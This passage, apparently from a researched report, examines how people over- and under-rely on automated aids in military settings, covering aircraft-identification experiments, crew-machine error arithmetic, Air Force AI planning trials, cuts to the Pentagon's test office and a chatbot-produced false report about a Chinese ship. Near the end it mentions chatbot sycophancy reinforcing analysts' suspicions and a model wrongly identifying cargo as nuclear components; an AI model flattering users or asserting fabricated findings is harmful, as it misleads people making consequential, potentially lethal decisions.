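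There were also few participants near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent therefore depends heavily on a small number of unusually well-informed people.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures general knowledge of AI. A participant who could program and followed AI news might still know nothing about the algorithm on the screen. A course on machine learning would not have taught the Patriot crews of 2003 which tracks their system tended to misclassify.

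Horowitz and Kahn told participants nothing about the algorithm except how thoroughly it had been tested. Participants with above-average trust in AI changed their answers substantially more often when they believed the algorithm was well tested. The description made less difference to those with below-average trust. Information about a system's reliability may therefore have little effect on operators who already distrust the technology.

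When the adviser was supposedly well trained, participants in the experiment changed their answers most often for the human analyst. They favoured the algorithm only when both advisers were still in training. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to any source that seems qualified.

### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were a reasonable substitute for military personnel in this task, since nothing suggested that the two groups would perform it differently. A later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gives reason to doubt that. It tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point on the same task in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

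In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate how often people switched when the advice was wrong, because the totals include trials in which it was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. By either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

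The cadets also responded more than comparable members of the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested, whether it was an algorithm or a human, while the description hardly affected the public's answers. The cadets' behavior is closer to calibrated trust, although the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right.

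Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the index against 0.25 for the public. But in the statistical model that compared the two groups, a person's AI background did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. The model was designed to detect a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one found in the earlier study. Even so, the result does not support the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

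Other differences could account for the result. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The public sample came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one institution, which had selected them. The cadets also recognised aircraft better, getting 77 per cent of practice answers correct against 52 per cent for the public. Practice scores did not predict the error in the model either, but five pictures are a crude measure of ability.

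More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. The cadets were more worried than the public about AI's dangers, but also more convinced of its benefits. These differences may reflect what West Point teaches or the sort of person who applies there.

Cadets are future officers, and most have never operated a weapon system on duty. The cadets who volunteered for this survey spent a median of 12 minutes on it and received a small course credit. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and late-career officers, who are more likely than cadets to supervise an automated system or to command those who do.

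### Decisions to kill and moral advice

People might be more careful with advice about whether to kill someone than with advice about a picture of an aircraft. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty and decide whether to kill, while a robot gave recommendations that sometimes, at random, contradicted their judgments.

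When this happened, participants reversed their identifications and decisions often enough for Holbrook and colleagues to call it overtrust. Whether the robot was physically present or only on a screen made no difference. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike. If people rely on a machine because of what they understand about its abilities, its appearance should not matter. But the effect was modest, and no lives depended on the participants' answers.

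People can be much more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, compared reactions to a robot and to a human adviser. Participants in both groups weighed the consequences of an action against moral rules, but those with the robot often questioned its right to advise them. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Another considered it useful for intelligence but not for advice. No participant reported following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

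These comments are weak evidence about behaviour. Few people would admit to following a machine blindly, and they may not notice when it has influenced them. Skitka's students also had a low opinion of their aid. The participants may nevertheless have separated the question of what is happening from the question of what someone should do about it, which a military system can blur. An operator might accept a machine's assessment of the situation without checking it and still feel in full control of the response. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made its own decision to fire, but it relied on the symbol on the screen to identify the threat.

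### Following a wrong assistant

More recent research on general-purpose AI assistants suggests that overreliance is common outside military tasks too. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in the Stanford Daily, describes experiments by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. When an AI assistant gave a wrong answer, users followed it about three-quarters of the time. Users also reported more confidence in their answers, even when they had followed a wrong one.

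That rate is far higher than the cadets' 8 per cent or the public's 18 per cent, but the experiments are not directly comparable. In the aircraft task, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and had to abandon it to follow the machine. Many people consult an assistant before they form a view, so they have nothing to compare its answer with. Requiring operators to record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation might therefore reduce commission errors, though it would take time that an air-defence crew may not have.

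Time pressure also seems to matter. According to Gupta, a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that users would accept a faulty answer instead of overriding it. Tripling the odds less than triples the probability. For example, someone who would otherwise accept 75 per cent of wrong answers (odds of 3 to 1) would accept 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1). Such an increase is hard to attribute to ignorance, because a deadline reduces a person's opportunity to use their knowledge of a machine without changing that knowledge.

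Gupta is arguing for limits on military AI and only summarizes the Wharton results. He does not establish how difficult the questions were, how often the assistant was right overall or what users had to lose by being wrong. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the users were careless or had good reason to rely on the assistant.

### Distrust and disuse

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when there is good reason to think the machine more reliable. It is one cause of disuse. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. Their own results suggest that people who know nothing about AI are slightly inclined to reject it, so ignorance can lead to too little reliance as well as too much.

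Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was much more common than automation bias among both cadets and the public. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, too small a difference to be meaningful. If these figures are correct, whatever made the cadets better than the public at resisting bad advice did not help them accept good advice.

But the figures probably overstate aversion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave the advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes roughly 524 trials. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to have included nearly every trial with an algorithm, not only those in which it disagreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer when the algorithm agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge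 a related problem, that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

The cadets' first judgements were more often correct than the other group's. This affects the comparison of aversion a good deal, because it would make the cadets appear more averse to the algorithm than they really were. It affects the finding on automation bias less, because wrong advice had more chances to mislead the cadets and still did so less often.

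Kahn and colleagues' main historical example, the Vincennes, has a similar problem. They describe it as a case in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the system's output. The official inquiry supports only the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the altitude correctly. The crew may have misread the figures or never looked at them, and neither requires distrust of the computer. In practice it is often hard to tell whether a crew rejected a reading or overlooked it, which makes it hard to know whether they need evidence that the system works or a better display.

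### Telling bias from sensible reliance

Following an automated aid that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily a sign of bias. If the aid is right much more often than its user, the user should usually accept its advice and will occasionally be wrong as a result. To call the reliance excessive, a researcher needs to know how accurate the aid and the user are, and what the user could have known about their accuracy.

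Suppose there are only two possible answers, as in the aircraft task, and the person and the aid make mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the person is right with probability *p* and the aid with probability *a*, the probability that the aid is right when they disagree is *a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]. The table gives this probability for the practice scores of the public and the cadets.

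| Person's accuracy alone | Aid right 50% of the time | Aid right 75% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (public) | 48% | 73% | 89% |
| 77% (cadets) | 23% | 47% | 73% |

*Chance that the aid is right when it disagrees with the person*

Judged by what the researchers had told them, typical members of the public in the nine-country experiment relied too little on the well-tested algorithm. On their own, they could hardly do better than a coin toss. If they took "extensive testing and training" to mean that an algorithm was right 90 per cent of the time, they should have sided with it in almost nine disagreements out of ten. Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations. Random advice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so they switched in a little under half of the disagreements.

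The advice they actually received was right only about half the time, so they relied on it too much. This did little harm, because their own answers were barely better. Following random advice would have hurt the cadets more, and they were right to be more stubborn. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore reflect a sensible use of their own abilities rather than a difference in bias.

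Skitka's experiment is less open to this objection because her students could check the aid against accurate gauges, without having to weigh their own opinion against the machine's. But looking at the gauges took attention away from the joystick, and the aid was usually right, so relying on it may still have been reasonable. The students' mistakes also had no serious consequences. A Patriot operator might check more carefully for fear of killing friendly forces, or less carefully for fear of an incoming missile, and a laboratory cannot ethically reproduce either fear.

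Most of the experiments were also short, and the machines failed often. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events in just over an hour. A real system may work for months without a serious error, which gives its operators far more reason to stop checking, so these experiments may understate complacency. The newer aircraft experiments did not measure omission errors, because participants could not act on anything the adviser had failed to report.

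The aircraft experiments and those of Holbrook and colleagues also cannot show whether knowing more about a machine helps operators decide which recommendations to doubt. The machine was wrong at random, so participants could not have predicted its errors however well they understood it. Real systems such as Patriot tend to fail under particular conditions, which operators could learn.

A fairer test would use an aid that fails under a few recognisable conditions. Researchers would teach half the operators those conditions, tell the other half only how often the aid fails, and see which group catches more of the aid's errors without rejecting more of its good advice. Skitka told her students only that the aid could fail, and Horowitz and Kahn told participants only how well their aid had been tested. Their results show that neither a general warning nor general familiarity with AI reliably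 prevents overreliance. They do not show whether Patriot crews would have done better if told which tracks the system was likely to get wrong.

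## Why a machine's test score does not predict how a crew performs with it

Developers can tell a crew how a system scored in tests, but an operator cannot work out from the usual scores alone how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on how common the threat is, which developers cannot know in advance, and on what the crew does with the machine's output, which testers rarely measure.

### What an alarm is worth

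Suppose an air-defence system guards a region during a short war in which the enemy fires 10 missiles and friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights. The system detects 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of friendly flights as missiles. These numbers are invented, although the flight total is close to that of the 2003 war in Iraq.

The system raises about 10 correct alarms and 40 false ones. Its developer can truthfully report that it classifies 99.9 per cent of all objects correctly, but four out of five alarms the operator sees are for friendly aircraft.

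The developer measures the share of missiles that set off an alarm, but the operator needs to know how many of the alarms come from missiles. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined objects that are missiles. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *db* / [*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)]. With 10 missiles among 40,010 objects, and a detection rate about 1,000 times the false-alarm rate, this chance is 20 per cent. It would be much higher if the system examined the same 10 missiles among far fewer other objects.

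| Friendly flights | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 71% |
| 40,000 | 40 | 20% |

The top row resembles a test range where testers fly as many missiles as aircraft. A crew that trained there would rightly learn to believe almost every alarm, but could keep doing so at a base under a busy air route.

Catching every missile would hardly help that crew, since it would add only 0.1 of a correct alarm. For nine in ten alarms to be real among 40,000 flights, the system could wrongly flag only about one flight in 36,000. Developers can usually reduce false alarms by setting stricter criteria for identifying a missile, but the system may then miss more missiles.

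The 20 per cent is also an average over all alarms. False alarms tend to cluster, for example around aircraft whose transponders have failed, so some alarms are much more likely to be true than others.

### When supervision makes a machine worse

A crew can reject false alarms, but it can also reject true ones. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *r* the share of those wrong outputs that the crew follows, and *o* the share of right outputs that the crew overrides. If there are only two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong output always corrects it, the error rate of crew and machine together is

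*e·r* + (1 − *e*)·*o*

The first term counts the machine's errors that the crew lets through, and the second counts the errors that the crew adds.

Suppose a machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and its crew follows 80 per cent of its wrong outputs and overrides 2 per cent of its right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, and the crew corrects 10 of them and follows the other 40. It also overrides 19 of the 950 right ones. That makes 59 errors, or 5.9 per cent, so the machine would have done better alone. The crew would be unlikely to notice, because it agrees with the machine nearly all the time and some of its overrides are right.

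Supervision reduces errors when *e·r* + (1 − *e*)·*o* is less than *e*, which rearranges to

(1 − *e*)·*o* < *e*·(1 − *r*)

The left side is the share of outputs that the crew wrongly overrides, and the right side is the share that it rightly overrides. A crew therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of its overrides are correct. In the example, 10 of the 29 overrides are correct. To break even while catching a fifth of the errors, the crew could override no more than about 1 per cent of the machine's correct outputs.

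This condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves, because the errors the crew must catch become rarer. With the same habits, the crew would reduce errors only if the machine were wrong more than about 9 per cent of the time. With a more accurate machine it would add errors, raising a 1 per cent error rate, for example, to 2.8 per cent. A real crew might do worse still, because people tend to check a very reliable machine less.

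A crew can still improve on the decisions of an accurate air-defence system. The system in the missile example classifies 99.9 per cent of objects correctly, but 80 per cent of its alarms are false. If the crew reviews only the alarms, it will stop 8 of the 40 mistaken engagements and wrongly stop an average of 0.2 real ones. If it also reviews every flight that the system considers friendly, and overrides 2 per cent of the correct classifications, it will create about 800 new false alarms. Designers therefore need to decide which outputs a crew should review before anyone can judge whether supervision helps.

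The model leaves out several things that matter in war. It counts all errors equally, although shooting down an ally and letting a missile through have different consequences. In the 5 per cent example, supervision is worthwhile if each error the crew corrects is more than 1.9 times as serious as each error it causes. If there are more than two possible answers, a crew may replace one wrong answer with another. Checking also takes time, and a crew facing an incoming missile may not have enough.

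The model's most serious simplification is that it treats *r* and *o* as constants, when both change with fatigue, workload and experience. A crew might follow 80 per cent of wrong outputs on average but nearly all of them in the one situation where the machine is least reliable. The model also leaves out work that has no error rate, such as deciding when to switch the machine off or answering for a death.

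### People and AI in controlled experiments

Researchers have tested many combinations of people and AI, mostly outside the armed forces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

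To combine different kinds of score, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as with a military decision-support system.

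Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from the same research team, in both of which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In the model above, people spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected for every 100 hotel reviews, and corrected 17 more than they spoiled for every 100 birds.

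Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If they are right, this is a problem for air defence, because armed forces have the strongest reasons to automate tasks that machines do better than people, and those are the tasks in which a supervisor is least able to tell when the machine is wrong.

Comparing a team with its better member is a somewhat strict test, because chance variation in the scores favours whichever member comes out ahead, and a commander may not know beforehand which one that will be. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, whereas an air-defence crew may be there mainly to handle rare cases. Even so, the results are evidence against the assumption that a person working with a good machine must do better than the machine alone.

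Newer AI has not clearly changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Almost none of these papers were in their earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than the better of the two working alone.

The gain over people alone is the better supported of these results, although smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can mean that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. The loss against the better partner comes from only 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents carried out the review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage in what they call a sanity check.

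Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This suggests giving a crew its own work, such as comparing a track with planned flight routes, rather than having it repeat the machine's classification. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

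In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments closer to military work, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first brought operators and software developers together in Las Vegas for two weeks in April, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

In the second test of the series, that summer, crews chose an aircraft and weapon for each target. Developers from six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this without AI, then built tools to help them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a contest between crews with the tools and crews without them. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team running the series, said the software produced 10 options in about eight seconds, while the operators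 took 16 minutes to produce three.

Some of the machine's options were unusable. Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software might recommend even when cloud would block the sensor's view. He expected that people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

Other accounts give larger numbers. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the AI produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that these were as accurate as people's. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

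Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unusable, and an officer who spent 10 seconds checking each option would need 50 minutes to find them. The eight seconds Claude reported covers only generating the options. A useful comparison would measure the time until somebody had chosen a sound option.

The third experiment, in September, compared tools from six companies with American, British and Canadian personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the people's, and that the people's plans took about 19 minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that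 the machines took tens of seconds.

Colonel John Ohlund, whose team ran the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most of them knew air operations but had to plan for land, sea, space and cyberspace too. They had to absorb about 20 pages of material, and many forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the best tool had converted the same material into a form its software could use. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational planning.

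Those conditions favoured the software, but a real war can also present a staff with unfamiliar problems and too much to read. A more important limitation is that the headline result compares machines with people. It gives the best tool's error rate, 3 per cent, but not how often an officer would accept its bad plans or reject its good ones. An officer who caught half of the bad plans would have to reject fewer than about 1.5 per cent of the good ones to improve on the tool's error rate. That is demanding for people whose own plans were viable less than half the time, although judging a plan may be easier than writing one.

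Operators may also refuse to use a tool. The War Zone describes earlier trials in which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### Displays that show goals, reasons and uncertainty

A display could help operators judge which outputs to doubt by showing how the machine reached them. In 2014 Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what such a display should contain. Its three levels match the three parts of situational awareness: perception, understanding and projection. The lowest level shows the machine's goals and current actions. The next adds the reasons for those actions, including the constraints the machine took into account. The highest adds the predicted outcomes and how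 uncertain they are.

An air-defence display built this way might show that the system has classified a track as an anti-radiation missile and is set to engage it. It would list the evidence, such as a steep descent towards the battery and no reply to an identification query. It would also give the probability that the classification is correct and the path a missile should follow over the next 20 seconds. With such a display, the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 might have noticed that a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder could produce the same evidence, but they would also have had more to read in the minute or less they had to act.

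A probability on the screen helps only if it is correct for the place where the crew is working. In the example of the 10 missiles, 99.9 per cent of alarms are real on a test range with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft. If the developer calibrated the display there, it would show "99.9% missile" to a crew in a crowded sky, where the true figure is 20 per cent. Someone would have to adjust the display for the local traffic and readjust it as the traffic changed.

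The experimental evidence is mixed on whether teams perform better when an AI explains itself. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how teams performed. But in their 2026 review, the gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself.

That later result does not show that explanations help people spot the AI's errors, because when the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to agree with it more often will raise their score. The invented figures below show how this could mislead a tester who measured only the average score.

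| Display | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs overridden | Joint error if the machine is wrong 20% of the time | Joint error if the machine is wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 5% | 20% | 42.5% |
| Informative explanation | 40% | 10% | 16% | 25% |

When the machine is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the persuasive explanation cuts the joint error from 28 to 20 per cent, even though the crew catches only half as many of the machine's mistakes. If jamming or an unfamiliar enemy then raises the machine's error rate to 50 per cent, the crew does slightly worse than with no explanation. The informative explanation helps in both conditions because it makes the crew better at telling good outputs from bad.

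An experiment can distinguish the two kinds of explanation only if it includes enough wrong outputs and reports how often people follow them separately from how often they reject right ones. The pooled results do not separate these rates. They give designers some reason to think explanations improve performance, but not enough reason to assume that an explanation will protect a crew when the machine fails.

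### What an operational test can measure

A military organisation can measure a crew and a machine together in an operational test. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that such testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications.

A test result applies to ordinary units only if the crews tested are ordinary too. An engineer from the manufacturer may recognise a doubtful track at once, so a test with that engineer at the console would measure knowledge that most crews lack. Testers therefore need people of the usual rank and experience, who have taken the course and read the manual that other units will get. If these crews perform badly, it may be hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the equipment and how much from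 the training, as Hawley's team found with Patriot in 2006. The combined result still matters to a commander who is about to send that equipment and those crews to war.

Scripted tests can miss failures even when the crew is typical. A crew that knows a target will appear that morning stays more alert than any crew can through weeks of empty screens. Script writers also tend to share the developers' assumptions about how a unit will use the system. A test lasting a few hours could not have exposed the loss of tracking at Dhahran, which took about 20 hours of continuous running to develop. Range safety rules keep crewed aircraft away from live missiles, so testers have to simulate the mixture of missiles and friendly aircraft that leads to fratricide.

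A test of affordable size can easily miss rare errors. If a system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of friendly flights, a test with 300 such flights has a 74 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 36,000, testers would need about 109,000 friendly flights without a false alarm.

Measuring the crew's response to errors is harder still. A machine that is wrong 5 per cent of the time will make about five errors in 100 outputs. If the crew follows four of them, the best estimate of *r* is 80 per cent, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. Testers can plant extra errors to improve the estimate, though a crew that finds several will become more suspicious than it would be on duty. They can also let the opposing side improvise, and can include long quiet periods before anything happens.

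Simulation can supply the flights that live tests leave out. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, says that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible" and that testers must keep checking simulations against physical tests. But a simulator contains only the faults that its developers thought to include. A simulator built before 2003 might have reproduced thousands of flights over Iraq without the interference that apparently created a false missile track.

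The report also says that measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration is more critical than ever as the armed forces adopt complex software and AI, and that surveys are often the only way to do it. Surveys can show that a crew is exhausted or finds a menu confusing, but they are poor at revealing overreliance, which operators may not notice in themselves. Testers need recordings they can compare with what was really in the sky to detect it.

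### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

The armed services run operational tests of their own weapons. Since 1983 the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has overseen the major ones and reported independently to the defence secretary and Congress, so someone outside the programme can report that crews cannot use a system well.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. The memo left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth estimated savings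 of $300 million a year.

Reports differ on the size of the cut because they start from different totals. Military Times counted 94 people in the office before the order, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) puts the budget cut at nearly 80 per cent. The office later regained some posts and had 45 authorised civilian positions by January 2026.

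Congress's auditors examined the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Remaining staff said they had to oversee more programmes, some in fields they did not know. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, and that by February 2026 the list covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route. Staff worried that the services might use that route to avoid some tests.

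They also told GAO that the cuts had increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. Their office lost most of its staff, so they have an interest in the matter, but they also know best what they no longer have time to check. GAO does not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops this way. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. They may be right about faults that the services find and report themselves. The cuts are likely to do more harm where a service has reason to play down a problem, as when Hawley's team came under pressure to support the release of Patriot's 2006 software.

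The test office presents its new approach as an improvement, promising in its annual report to combine the contractor's tests with the government's and identify shortfalls early. Ding would probably welcome this, and in December 2025 GAO likewise recommended involving testers early and asking users for comments throughout development. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. But early involvement requires staff, and the department had not carried out any of the 13 by August 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

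The letter, from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, also objects to a newer restriction. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The department's reason, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), is that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. The danger is real, since a list of a weapon's faults helps an enemy as well as its crew. Authorised personnel with a military access card can still read the reports, but outside researchers have lost a way to check whether the problems testers found ever reached operators' manuals and courses.

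## Language models and AI targeting software in military use

Testers can plan an operational test only if they know what people will use a system for. Patriot shoots down missiles and aircraft, and the McCain's console steered a ship, so testers could at least list the situations that mattered most. A chatbot is harder to test because an analyst may use it to translate a message and then to draft a report for a commander. Chatbots run on language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text to generate more of it. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to give such tools to all its three million military and civilian staff. It also used AI software to help choose targets in a war against Iran.

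### What changes when a system learns from data

Engineers wrote the criteria that Patriot used to classify tracks, so the British inquiry could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. A language model has no comparable set of written criteria. Its developers choose the data and the training method, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers are mostly good. Developers can measure how often the model is wrong on a set of test questions, but they cannot fully predict which new questions it will get wrong. The model may also produce false statements, called hallucinations, that are as fluent as its true ones.

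In Norman's account of the designer's and the user's conceptual models, the main difficulty is conveying what the designer knows. The designers of a language model don't fully understand it either, so even a perfect manual could give operators only part of what they need. Users have to supply some of the rest. An analyst who reads shipping documents every day might discover before the developer does that a model misreads a certain kind of cargo code.

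A general-purpose tool also has no fixed list of uses. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is supposed to let staff "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Deep research alone covers thousands of tasks, and a model will be reliable at some and unreliable at others. An instructor can teach a Patriot crew which tracks the system tends to misclassify, but nobody could list every research task at which a model is unreliable.

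Updates can make users' knowledge of a model out of date. Suppose an analyst checks 300 of a model's answers on a routine task and finds no mistakes, so she can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on that task is below about 1 per cent. If the company replaces the model the following week, her evidence applies to a product she no longer uses. The new version may be better on average but fail in different cases, and the screen may look the same. A Patriot crew knew when its software had changed, because installing the new version shut the battery down for an hour or two.

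Users also build part of the system. They write prompts, which are instructions to the model, and combine several prompts and documents into a routine. A colleague who takes over the routine operates something another user designed, probably without a manual or a test. The only person who knows why a prompt contains a particular sentence may move to another post within a year.

Some evidence suggests that people check language models' answers too little. In March, Defense One (2026) described experiments at Wharton, also cited by Gupta, in which users spent less and less time scrutinising answers and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". If they are right, teaching analysts about a model's faults will not be enough. A Princeton paper found that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, gives people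 false confidence. If an analyst already suspects a ship, a chatbot may therefore restate that suspicion more convincingly.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September. The article relies on four unnamed people familiar with the incident, and neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned responded to CNN's questions.

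The episode began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered this information into a chatbot. The chatbot's answer, based on open sources and secret signals intelligence, wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

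The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and found out how the analyst had produced it. According to the Indian Express, more experienced analysts checked the underlying information and caught the mistake. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and another said it "almost started a war".

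CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. Accounts of CNN's story also differ on who combined the sources. The Indian Express writes that the analyst fed them into the chatbot already combined, while Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* says that the chatbot combined them. An analyst who selected the sources could check the claim against each one. If the chatbot found and merged them, the analyst may have seen little more than a conclusion. A chatbot that could search secret files itself was almost certainly a government system, whereas an analyst could have pasted text into a commercial one. A former senior official told CNN, though, that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff."

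The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. The analyst could see that the finding was a chatbot's answer, but in the standard format it looked like any other intelligence report, and its readers had no particular reason to scrutinise it. The Patriot crews of 2003 knew that they were relying on a computer, but the officers preparing to board the ship could not adjust their trust in a chatbot if they did not know that anyone had used one.

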